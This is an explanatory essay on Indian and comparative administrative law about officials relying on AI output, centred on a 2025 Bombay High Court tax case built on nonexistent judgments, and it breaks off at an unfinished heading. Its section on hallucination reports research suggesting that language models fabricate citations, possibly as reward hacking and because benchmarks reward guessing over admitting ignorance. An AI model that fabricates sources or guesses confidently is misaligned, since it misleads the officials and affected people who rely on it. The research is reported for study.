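# Non-arbitrariness and application of mind in official decisions that use AI output

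## What the law asks of an official decision, and where a language model enters it

Administrative law governs how public officials use their statutory powers, such as a tax officer's power to fix a company's bill or a customs officer's power to impose a penalty. Much of it concerns how officials reach their decisions. It requires non-arbitrariness, which means that public authorities must decide on relevant grounds and by a rational and fair process. It also requires what Indian courts call application of mind, which means that the authorised official must personally consider the facts, the law and the affected person's case before deciding. Officials now use large language models, which are AI systems that learn from a very large body of text and produce new text in reply to a request. Some of the text they produce is false, and an official who relies on it without checking can breach either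 duty.

### One tax assessment

A Bombay High Court judgment of October 2025 shows the parts of such a decision. The full text is in TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025). KMG Wires, a private company, declared an income of Rs 3.09 crore (a crore is ten million) for the assessment year 2023-24. In March 2025 an assessing officer of the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which handles tax assessments online, assessed its income at Rs 27.91 crore.

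Two additions account for the whole difference. The officer disallowed Rs 2.16 crore of purchases from a supplier, mainly, he wrote, because the supplier had not answered a notice asking for information. He also added Rs 22.66 crore for loans from the company's directors. Indian tax law lets an officer treat unexplained credits in a company's books as income. The officer used the loans' peak balance, the highest amount outstanding, and included what the company already owed at the start of the year. He cited three judgments for that step.

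None of the three exists. The supplier had in fact replied with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns nineteen days before the order.

An assessing officer works for the department that collects the tax, but when he fixes a liability he acts as a quasi-judicial authority, meaning an official or body outside the courts that decides a person's rights or liabilities after hearing them. The hearing normally opens with a show-cause notice, which tells the person what the department alleges and asks for an answer before any order. KMG Wires got no such notice about the peak balance, and no calculation explaining the sum. The process ends with a reasoned order (Indian lawyers also say "speaking order"), a written decision that gives the officer's reasons and answers the person's main points. It need not be as elaborate as a court's judgment, but the Supreme Court of India,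 in *S.N. Mukherjee vs. Union of India* (1990), asked for reasons clear enough to show that the authority had duly considered the points in dispute.

KMG Wires appealed to the Commissioner of Income-Tax (Appeals), who can review the officer's findings of fact and application of the law, and can change the figure. The company also asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official made a decision lawfully, not whether it was the best one. The department's lawyer argued that the company should finish its appeal first. The judges disagreed, because the officer had ignored the supplier's reply and given no notice about the loans. They set aside (cancelled) the order and remanded the case to the officer for a new decision. He had to issue a proper show-cause notice, hold a personal hearing and give at least seven days' notice of any judgment he meant to rely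 on. The judges took no view on whether the Rs 22.66 crore was taxable, so KMG Wires may still have to pay tax on it.

Nobody established where the three judgments came from. The judges left it to the department to show that, and warned officers against relying blindly on AI results. A news agency report in ThePrint described the judgments as AI-generated, which is likely but goes slightly further than the court did.

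### How the two duties differ

Indian courts derive the rule against arbitrariness from Article 14 of the Constitution, the guarantee of equality. They ask whether an official act rests on a discernible and reasonable principle. In the Supreme Court of India's *East Coast Railway & Anr vs Mahadev Appa Rao & Ors* (2010), a case about a railway office that cancelled a typing test without giving reasons, the judges treated failure to apply the mind as one of several forms of arbitrariness. They also called application of mind a threshold requirement, separate from the question of whether the material was strong enough to support the decision.

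An official can think hard about a case and still decide it arbitrarily. Suppose the officer had read all 100 pages from the supplier and matched every invoice, then disallowed the purchases because he believed that metal traders as a class pay too little tax. His decision would be arbitrary because that ground is irrelevant to the case.

The opposite failure is to reach a defensible result without thinking about it, and the actual KMG Wires order comes close to that. The department's lawyer told the court that a verification team had visited the supplier's address and found no such business working there. A guard remembered some copper extraction about a year and a half earlier. This may well be a good reason to doubt the purchases, but the officer never weighed it against the supplier's reply, because he thought there was no reply. On the logic of *East Coast Railway*, a court need not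 assess how good the department's evidence was, because the officer had not considered the case it was supposed to answer. Such an order is arbitrary in the wide sense even if its figure turns out to be right.

An officer who checks every citation in a machine-written draft, and nothing else, has confirmed that his legal grounds exist but has not considered what the taxpayer said.

Courts cannot observe an official's thinking, so they judge it by the order and whatever the official put on file at the time. They do not let the official fill gaps later in an affidavit, a rule whose history begins in 1936. In the KMG Wires case, the tax department tried to repair its assessment in September 2025, six months after making it, by issuing a rectification order about the missing judgments. The judges still cancelled the assessment.

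### Why a language model invents a citation

A hallucination is plausible model output that is false or has no source, such as an invented judgment or an invented paragraph attributed to a real one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the two stages of building a model.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to the patterns of an enormous collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with an easier task: looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. A model that does badly at the easier task must also produce errors. For a model without any further training they prove that

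$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate when judging a set of examples, half of them valid and half errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small, the share of the model's output that is wrong is at least about twice its error rate on the judging task.

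Some things, such as spelling, are easy to learn in this way because they follow a pattern. Birthdays don't, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A legal citation is arguably a mixture of the two. Its form (two party names, a year, an abbreviated law report, a page number) is as regular as spelling, but the number assigned to a particular dispute is as arbitrary as a birthday, and an ordinary tax judgment may appear in very few places. A model can therefore format a citation correctly without having reliable details to put in it. Academic references show a similar mixture. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that earlier researchers often found real authors' names attached to made-up titles.

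The second stage, post-training, is meant to reduce such errors, and to some extent it does. But the tests developers use to compare models mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

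Asking a language model for sources may make it fabricate more. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to openly downloadable models, some only pretrained and some also post-trained, with and without a request for citations. The request raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained models by 47.8 percentage points relative to the pretrained-only models. Naboulsi leaves open whether training had rewarded answers that look well sourced or the models were simply following the instruction. His rates are not those of an ordinary office, because his models were smaller than the leading commercial ones and he wrote a third of the questions so that no correct citation exists.

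But those unanswerable questions resemble one kind of official request. Counsel for KMG Wires told the court that several High Courts, including Bombay's, had refused to let officers add the opening balance of loans. If that is right, hardly any judgments in favour of adding it existed for anyone who asked a model for them.

It is hard to say how often models invent law today. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. The rate of invented or mismatched cases fell from around 25% for the early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Stronger models have come out since. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from decided Thai cases. The best, with a tool for searching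 the statutes, scored 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai bar examiners' rubric, but that score covers the verdict and the reasoning, not how often a model invents law. The measured rate also depends on the reference used for checking. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same text against two versions of one national registry and found hallucination rates of 15–21% with one and 0.1–1.1% with the other.

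### Four points of entry

A model's output can enter an assessment like that of KMG Wires when the officer researches the law, reviews the record, writes the reasons, or decides the result. The remedy at each stage is to verify the output against the original source or the case record before relying on it. Skipping this check causes different problems at each stage.

Officers look for precedents, which are earlier court decisions that guide later ones, and they need the ratio of each, the legal proposition that it decides. Liu and colleagues, working from American court filings, found several ways for a citation to be false. The case may not exist, its name may be attached to another case's reference, or the page number or quotation may be wrong. The case may also be real but not support the proposition, which an officer will not discover by confirming that it exists. Tools that search a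 legal database before answering reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial tools of this sort hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A model can also supply the wrong version of a real provision. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of some 156,000 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed, and a tax officer has to apply the law of the year he is assessing.

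An officer who bases a liability on a judgment that does not exist or does not support his claim risks breaching the duty of non-arbitrariness. This is also unfair, because the person held liable cannot answer a judgment they cannot find. In September 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a customs penalty of Rs 425.28 crore that rested on citations of this kind.

**Summarising the record.** An officer who relies on a model's summary may never learn what the person's case is. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes how models doing legal work can distort or overgeneralise the facts in an authoritative text they have been given. Researchers had noticed unfaithful summaries years before the current generation of models. Omission is probably worse for an official, who can't tell from a fluent two-page summary what it leaves out. If a tool had condensed the KMG Wires file and dropped the supplier's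 reply, the officer would have written what he did write, that no reply had come. Nothing in the judgment connects his actual mistake with AI. In the hypothetical case, he would have considered the summary instead of the supplier's case, which puts the duty to apply his mind at risk.

**Drafting reasons.** In *S.N. Mukherjee* the Supreme Court quoted a 1957 British committee, which thought that decisions improve when officials must set out their reasons, because the officials are then more likely to have thought them through. The Court also held that the duty to record reasons guarantees consideration and leaves less room for arbitrariness. This assumes that the person who signs the reasons worked them out. A language model can write three pages of orderly reasoning for a conclusion the officer reached in a minute, or for the opposite conclusion if he asks for that. This again puts application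 of mind at risk, and it also affects the courts, which rely on the reasons as their main evidence that the officer applied his mind. Unlike an order without reasons, an order with model-written reasons may not look defective. Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* (2026) makes a similar point about AI material that weakens the safeguards while appearing to be elaborate legal reasoning.

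**Recommending the outcome.** An officer could ask the model whether to add the directors' loans to income, and for how much. Taking advice is lawful, but the officer named in the statute must make the decision himself. Casemine's *The Doctrine of Non-Application of Mind in Indian Jurisprudence* gives the standard example, a Bombay police commissioner whose order on a licence merely carried out instructions from the provincial government. An officer who signs whatever the model proposes is in much the same position, except that the instructions come from a system that holds no office. The usual answer is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output and makes the final decision. This protects application of mind only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). If the recommendation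 also rests on something irrelevant, such as the tax record of other companies with similar names, the officer who adopts it decides arbitrarily as well.

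## How courts came to require a deciding mind and reasons, 1936 to 2019

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture lowered the commissions that firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms brought fifty suits against the order, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941. The Court had to decide whether an official must personally study a case before signing the order, how much of the work staff may do, and whether anyone may question the official about it afterwards. Courts in other countries faced similar questions, and by 2019 their answers had much in common.

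### Who must decide

*Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned a statute that allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to fix rates only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the evidence, an Assistant Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The firms challenging the order alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew only what employees had told him in private. The trial court struck out this allegation, but the U.S. Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Hughes, restored it because an order made that way would be void.

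If the Secretary had assigned the matter to the Assistant Secretary, who had then heard the argument, found the facts and made the order, Hughes would have asked only whether the law allowed the assignment. He objected because, by the firms' account, the official who heard the argument took no responsibility for the result, and the Secretary made the order without having heard the argument. The government replied that a court could check whether the evidence supported the findings. But courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive, and Hughes thought they could do so only on the assumption that the official had considered the evidence.

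Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and by hearing he meant considering the evidence and argument. Argument could be written, an examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, provided that the Secretary then appraised it himself. The Secretary wrote in his order that he had carefully considered the entire record, but Hughes refused to treat such a statement as proof.

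The case went back for trial, and *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court's later decision, describes the Secretary's testimony. The transcript of evidence was about 10,000 pages long, with over 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. He had read parts of it to get the general sense, taken home the firms' briefs and a transcript of the argument, and discussed the case with officials of his department's Bureau of Animal Industry. The Bureau had written the 180 findings of fact, which he signed after changing a few rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he answered that it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's men.

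The Court assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, but cancelled the order because the Bureau had also prosecuted the case against the firms, and they did not see its proposed findings until they received the order. Hughes compared this to a judge who lets the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings, discusses them with him in private and then adopts them. The government asked for a rehearing and complained that the Court had reversed itself. The Court refused, and described the fault more broadly: the Secretary had not made the findings on his own consideration of the evidence. The 1938 ruling therefore supports a narrow rule about disclosure, and arguably a wider one against adopting findings that someone else has made.

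The Bombay police commissioner who carried out the provincial government's instructions on a licence had made two decisions about the same cinema, and the Supreme Court of India treated them differently in *Commissioner Of Police, Bombay v. Gordhandas Bhanji* (1951). In July 1947 he gave Bhanji permission to build, but he later swore that he had been fully satisfied that he ought to refuse and had agreed only at the urging of an advisory committee. Justice Bose held the permission valid because the government had set up the committee to give this kind of advice, and nobody suggested that it had overborne the commissioner's will. He was free to act on the advice even though he would have decided differently without it.

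In September the commissioner wrote to Bhanji that the Government had directed him to say that the permission was cancelled. Under the licensing rules only the commissioner could cancel the permission, so his letter did not cancel it. Bose added that the commissioner could have taken the Government's wishes into account, as long as he used his own judgment and made the order himself. On this reasoning, a recommendation may lawfully change an official's mind, and may even be the only reason for his decision, but he can't pass on somebody else's decision as his own.

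Andhra Pradesh later planned to nationalise bus routes in its Krishna district, and the private operators had a statutory right to a personal hearing. Under the state's rules of business, the Secretary of the Transport Department heard them and the Chief Minister approved the scheme. In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao* (1958), the Supreme Court quashed the scheme, partly because the Secretary headed the department that was promoting it. Justice Subba Rao also wrote that if one person hears while another decides, the hearing "becomes an empty formality", because the person deciding cannot watch the witnesses, clear up his doubts or respond to argument. Justice Wanchoo wrote separately because he could not fully agree that the scheme was unlawful. When the Chief Minister later heard the objections himself, the Supreme Court of India (1959) found no breach of natural justice, the Indian and English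 term for the basic rules of a fair hearing.

In *Pradyat Kumar Bose*, decided almost three years before *Gullapalli*, the same Court upheld a chief justice's dismissal of a court official after another judge had held the inquiry. The official had had the chance to answer everything against him. The stricter rule in *Gullapalli* seems to apply only when a statute promises a personal hearing before the deciding authority.

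English law at first focused on the department rather than the individual official. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision, although the regulations gave the power to the commissioners, in practice the minister. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. According to the extracts in *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all personally, and that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. A minister who leaves an important matter to someone too junior must answer for it in Parliament. Greene also held that, without bad faith, a court could not review whether such a decision was reasonable, which left Parliament as nearly the only check on it.

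The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of this principle in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). The authorities had interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, in 1973 on an order signed by a junior minister. The legislation applied "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism. Lord Kerr concluded from the legislation's framework and language, and from the gravity of the consequences, that the Secretary of State had to decide personally. The burden was not too great, since Merlyn Rees had personally considered every such order after taking office in March 1974. The detention was therefore unlawful, and so were Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona* (2020) regards the ruling as consistent with the earlier cases, because Greene's principle has less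 force where a personal decision is no great burden.

In 2023 the British Parliament enacted provisions to reverse the effect of the ruling, as the Oxford Law Faculty's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform* describes. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a minister complains that the challenge came over forty years late and that no earlier case had raised the doubt. But a legal adviser to the Attorney General had raised it privately in July 1974, and Adams appealed after that opinion came to light.

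### What the official must consider, and what staff may do

Many statutes let an official act when he is "of the opinion" that something is so. In *Barium Chemicals v Company Law Board* (1966), the Supreme Court of India had to decide whether such words put that opinion beyond review. The Board could order an investigation of a company if in its opinion there were circumstances suggesting fraud. In an affidavit, its chairman gave the circumstances behind the order as delay in building the factory, continuing losses, a fall in the share price, and the resignation of several prominent directors. The Court struck the order down by three votes to two. The majority agreed that the opinion was for the Board to form, but held that the circumstances it relied on had to exist and be capable of suggesting fraud. Those the chairman gave suggested, at most, bad management. Justice Shelat wrote that a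 court could set an order aside for non-application of mind if nobody could have formed the opinion on the facts relied on.

The High Court of Australia dealt with a missing fact in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal claimants, and the minister had to consider the commissioner's comments on the harm to others before making the grant. The comments understated the loss to Peko-Wallsend, a mining company with an interest in a uranium deposit there, partly because the company had told the inquiry little about it. The company then wrote to the government to correct the understatement. A new minister approved the grant on the basis of a departmental paper that did not mention the company's letters.

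The High Court held the minister's decision invalid, although he had acted in good faith and probably read everything his department gave him. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read all the papers and may rely on a summary. But if the summary omits a material fact that he must consider, he has not considered it. The minister also had to use the most recent information the department held, because its files counted as being in his possession. Justice Mason set limits. The omission must concern something the statute obliges the official to consider, it must not be trivial, and the official still decides how much weight to give each factor.

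These cases allow staff to collect, analyse and summarise evidence, recommend a result and draft the reasons. Under *Carltona*, a responsible official may decide in the minister's name unless the statute requires the minister to decide personally. An official who relies on a summary bears the risk that it is incomplete. This seems fair because the affected person did not choose the summariser and usually never sees the summary. If the staff who draft the findings have also argued one side of the case, as the Bureau of Animal Industry had, the affected person must see the proposed findings and have a chance to answer them. No judge in these cases had to consider whether a machine could take the place of staff.

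### How arbitrariness became a ground of its own

For its first two decades, Article 14 of the Indian Constitution mostly protected people against unequal treatment. A person who relied on it usually had to point to someone in a similar position whom the state had treated better. In *E.P. Royappa v State of Tamil Nadu* (1974), the state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, complained that the government had moved him to less important posts. He lost on the facts, but Justice Bhagwati wrote that equality and arbitrariness are "sworn enemies". On this view an arbitrary act is itself unequal, so a complainant does not need to show that someone else was treated better. The constitutional lawyer H.M. Seervai objected that the text of Article 14 mentions equality, not reasonableness, but the courts followed Bhagwati.

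The Supreme Court soon applied the doctrine to procedure. In 1977 the Indian government impounded the passport of Maneka Gandhi, the daughter-in-law of the former prime minister, "in the interests of the general public", and refused to tell her why. In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978) the Court held that a procedure that takes away personal liberty must be fair, just and reasonable, a requirement it drew partly from Article 14. She was entitled to reasons and to a hearing, though the hearing could come after the government had taken the passport.

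In *Shayara Bano v Union of India* (2017), the Court struck down, by three to two, a form of instant divorce available to Muslim husbands. Justice Nariman needed a test for legislation, and defined a manifestly arbitrary measure as one made capriciously, irrationally or without an adequate determining principle. The last phrase is perhaps the most useful for individual decisions. An officer who adds a director's loans to income in one case but not in another, and cannot say how the cases differ, has no determining principle.

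A US statute told judges to set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" agency action, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court explained in some detail what that meant. The road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. It withdrew the rule in 1981 because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that owners could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. All nine judges found that, even if the belts were useless, the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone.

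Justice White wrote that an agency usually acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of view or by expertise. He also required a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made. Failing to consider an important aspect of the problem is close to what an Indian court would call non-application of mind.

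### Reasons

In India the duty to give reasons came partly from tax and customs cases. The Supreme Court held in *Siemens Engineering* (1976), a customs dispute, that every quasi-judicial order must be supported by reasons. In 2010 Justice Ganguly restated the case law as fifteen propositions in *Kranti Associates v Masood Ahmed Khan*, where a consumer commission had dismissed a case without adequate reasons of its own. Most of the propositions cover the familiar purposes of reasons, but one requires reasons to be cogent, clear and succinct. Under the same proposition, a pretence of reasons, or "rubber-stamp reasons", does not amount to a valid decision-making process, so an order can fail even if it has several pages headed "Reasons".

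The Supreme Court of Canada gave the fullest account of what adequate reasons contain. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the registrar of citizenship had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. The law denied citizenship by birth to the children of foreign diplomats and of other representatives or employees of a foreign government in Canada. The registrar adopted a government analyst's report, which concluded that this exception covered spies.

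The judges accepted the analyst's report as the registrar's reasons and examined it as strictly as if she had written it herself. The report did not deal properly with the rest of the provision, which pointed to people with diplomatic privileges, or with the relevant treaties and judgments, so the decision was unreasonable. In general, they held, reasons must show a rational chain of analysis from the evidence to the result and must engage with the parties' central arguments. Only a sufficiently serious flaw will justify overturning a decision.

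For decades, South African judges had asked whether an official "applied his mind" to the matter, a phrase almost identical to the one Indian courts used. South Africa's Parliament put much of this law into the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000. Under the Act, a court may review a decision if the official followed someone else's unauthorised dictates, ignored relevant considerations, relied on irrelevant ones, or acted arbitrarily. The decision must also be rationally connected to the information before the official and to the reasons he gave. A person affected by the decision can ask for written reasons. If the official does not give adequate ones, the court presumes, unless he proves otherwise, that he had no good reason.

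### The elements of a lawful decision

The requirements in these cases reduce to five, each of which an order can fail independently of the others.

1. The authorised person decides. This is the official whom the statute names or someone who may lawfully act for him, as in *Carltona*. In *Gordhandas Bhanji* the Government, which had no power to cancel, made the decision.
2. He exercises an independent judgment. He may accept advice and may even be persuaded against his first view, but he must be free to reject it.
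3. He considers the record, meaning the evidence and the affected person's answer to it. A fair summary is enough, but if it omits something material that he was obliged to consider, as in *Peko-Wallsend*, the decision fails.
4. He relies on relevant grounds only, and on facts that exist and can support the conclusion, as *Barium Chemicals* requires.
5. He gives reasons that connect the facts to the result and answer the main points against it.

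The first three elements make up application of mind. The fourth is the core of non-arbitrariness, and courts use the reasons an official gives to judge whether the other elements were met. The elements apply most strictly to quasi-judicial decisions. Hughes limited his 1936 rule to proceedings in which an official must take and weigh evidence, and distinguished these from ordinary executive action, where officials have far more freedom in how they inform themselves.

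### Why courts seldom question the official

The Kansas City dispute came before the Supreme Court for the last time in 1941, on an appeal by the government. After the 1938 ruling the Secretary reopened the case, took new evidence and in 1939 issued new findings to decide who should get over half a million dollars in disputed commissions held by the trial court. This time the trial court let the firms question him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The firms emphasised a memorandum in their favour that he had disregarded, and the court held the new order invalid.

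In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have been questioned about how he reached his decision. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter reasoned that an official who decides in a similar way deserves the same respect. The Secretary's findings showed that he knew of the changed conditions at the market and had weighed them, and Frankfurter concluded that the court had no duty to look further.

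Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought it plain that the Secretary had not considered the firms' higher costs. The new findings kept the old rates exactly and, with one immaterial exception, left every cost finding unchanged to the fourth decimal place. Roberts could see this without testimony by comparing the old and new findings.

The 1941 ruling makes the 1936 rule hard to enforce. In 1938 the Court knew how the Secretary had dealt with the 10,000 pages because he had told the trial court. Since 1941, someone who suspects that an official signed an order without reading the file can rarely question him about it. There are good reasons for this limit, because officials who decide thousands of cases can't defend each one in the witness box, and an official who expects questions about his private discussions may stop having them. But the ruling also protects an official who did not read the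 file if his order looks complete.

American courts have kept some exceptions to the rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a road through a park in Memphis, the Secretary of Transportation had made no formal findings, and the Supreme Court said the trial judge might have to call officials to explain the decision. Where findings exist, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how strong the evidence must be. The Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Documents showed he had wanted the question long before, and that his department had prompted the Justice Department's request. The Court rejected the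 explanation as contrived, but even in that case it had earlier stopped the challengers from questioning the Secretary under oath.

Courts shield officials from questioning, but in return they don't let officials improve their orders afterwards. The Supreme Court of India applied this rule in *Gordhandas Bhanji*, where the commissioner swore that the cancellation had been his own decision. Justice Bose answered that a public order means what its words say, and that an officer can't change it by later explaining what he meant. In *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1977) the Court extended the rule to reasons that an authority first gives in an affidavit, because otherwise an order that was invalid when made could later become valid. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court has judged agencies only by the grounds they gave at the time.

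### Copied and mechanical orders

Indian tax officers were failing these requirements well before language models were available. Typically, an officer mechanically copies another body's conclusions into a notice, receives an answer, and confirms the demand in words that would fit any case.

The Delhi High Court's *Tata Motors Limited versus Goods and Service Tax Officer* (2024) is typical. In January 2024 the carmaker received a show-cause notice proposing a demand of Rs 23.82 crore. The department enclosed the findings of a special audit, under headings such as late filing and excess tax credit, but added no reasons of its own. The company replied in detail under each heading and attached supporting documents. In his order, the officer wrote that he had examined the reply and found it "not satisfactory", and he confirmed the demand on the basis of the discrepancies he had already notified.

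The judges held that this showed on its face that he had not applied his mind to the reply. He had to consider the reply on its merits first, and could have asked for more details if he needed them. They set the order aside, gave the company 30 days to add to its reply, and required a personal hearing and a speaking order. As in the KMG Wires case, they took no view on whether the tax was due.

An order can state a ground and still show no application of mind, as in a Punjab and Haryana High Court case reported by TaxGuru. Bagga Vet Pharma, a trader in animal feed supplements, faced a demand of Rs 2.30 crore for tax credits that the department said it should have given up. The trader had sent replies, reconciliation statements and official circulars, and the department had dropped the same claim for an earlier year after considering its replies. The order of December 2025 gave no reason for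 rejecting the explanation. It said only that the matter was "sub-judice", meaning still before a court, and did not explain how the officer had reached that view. The High Court quashed the order in 2026 for complete non-application of mind, and allowed the authorities to start again once they had considered the replies.

Copying from an auditor does not by itself make a decision unlawful. In the Tata Motors case, the judges cancelled the order but sent the notice back to the officer for a fresh decision. The audit was real, and the company had the audit's findings and could answer them heading by heading. The judges objected to how the officer dealt with the company's answer.

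Taxo.online's *A notice founded on non-existent or wrong facts* (2026) describes a tax notice that the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside in April 2026. The Punjab tax authorities had told Abbott Healthcare that it had claimed too much credit and underpaid tax, relying mainly on an audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor. The department admitted in court that the Comptroller had never audited the company. The figures came from an internal departmental audit, and the company had not received the report. The court set the notice aside because it rested on an audit that did not exist and gave the company too little detail to answer. Taxo.online's account does not mention AI, but the mistake resembles citing an invented judgment. The department relied on an authoritative source that did not exist, and it would have found the mistake by checking its own file.

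## Decisions by computer before language models, 2015 to 2023

Public agencies used computers for much of their calculating, sorting and summarising years before language models were available to them. Between 2018 and 2023, judges in Australia, Italy, Canada and the European Union had to apply existing legal duties to decisions in which a program had calculated an amount, generated a letter, presented the file or produced a score. They disagreed mainly about whether a person must have thought about the case and how a court could tell.

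### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, used a computer program to find and reclaim overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The program compared these reports with the tax office's figures, which came from employers and often covered a whole year. If the tax figure was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs held several years earlier. If the recipient sent no payslips, the program divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

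Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings for those thirteen fortnights. The program would average her income over the whole year, attribute A$1,000 to each of those fortnights, and treat her as overpaid in all of them. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but most people who claim benefits for part of a year don't have steady earnings.

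Before the scheme, staff investigated such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, the department left that work to recipients, which let it raise the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to several hundred thousand.

In 2019 Deanna Amato, who had received a student allowance in 2012, challenged a debt of about A$2,750 in the Federal Court of Australia. The department had already put her tax refund towards the debt. When it eventually used her actual pay, it calculated that she had been overpaid A$1.48. The government conceded the case in November 2019, and the court declared by consent that the demand was invalid, because nothing before the decision-maker could show that she owed the money. An annual income total does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. In *Barium Chemicals*, the Supreme Court of India had set a similar requirement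 that there be material capable of supporting the decision. Because the government conceded, the Federal Court never had to consider whether it mattered that a computer had made the calculation.

A class action followed. Justice Murphy, who approved its settlement in 2021, recorded that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence) reported in July 2023. Its head, the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, rejected debts calculated by averaging in several cases, but the department did not appeal or change the program. Holmes recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated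 decisions, under which there would be a clear route to review and the programs' rules would be published so that independent experts could examine them.

An officer who checked each debt by repeating the calculation would have found nothing wrong, because the arithmetic was correct. To find the problem, the officer would have had to ask whether an average could prove a debt.

### The Italian teachers

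Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country under a 2015 recruitment law. Some teachers were sent far from home, or to a level of school they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and the ministry could not show the teachers why.

The case reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which ruled for the teachers in judgment 2270 of April 2019. The judges approved of automation for large, standardised procedures like this one. But they treated the software's rules as an administrative act in their own right, so officials had to exercise any discretion when they set the rules, and a court could review the rules in full. The ministry also had to be able to explain, in terms an ordinary reader could follow, who had designed the program, what data it used and what priorities it applied. Its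 failure to do so was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

In 2018 a lower court in Rome held that no procedure, however large or complicated, could justify replacing an official's own examination with an impersonal mechanism. Italy's Council of State rejected that view in three judgments of December 2019 and saw no reason to limit automation to decisions that leave officials no choice. Instead it set conditions, drawn partly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. People must be able to know and understand the rule, the program must not discriminate, and a human being must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The Council also held that the software's makers could not keep its workings confidential, reasoning that whoever supplies a tool for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that goes with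 it.

Under these judgments, the official does the thinking when the program is designed, and the results are checked at the end. This works for a program that applies a written rule in the same way to every teacher. It would also have caught the error in Robodebt, but only if the person checking had been allowed to question the rule.

### A letter nobody read

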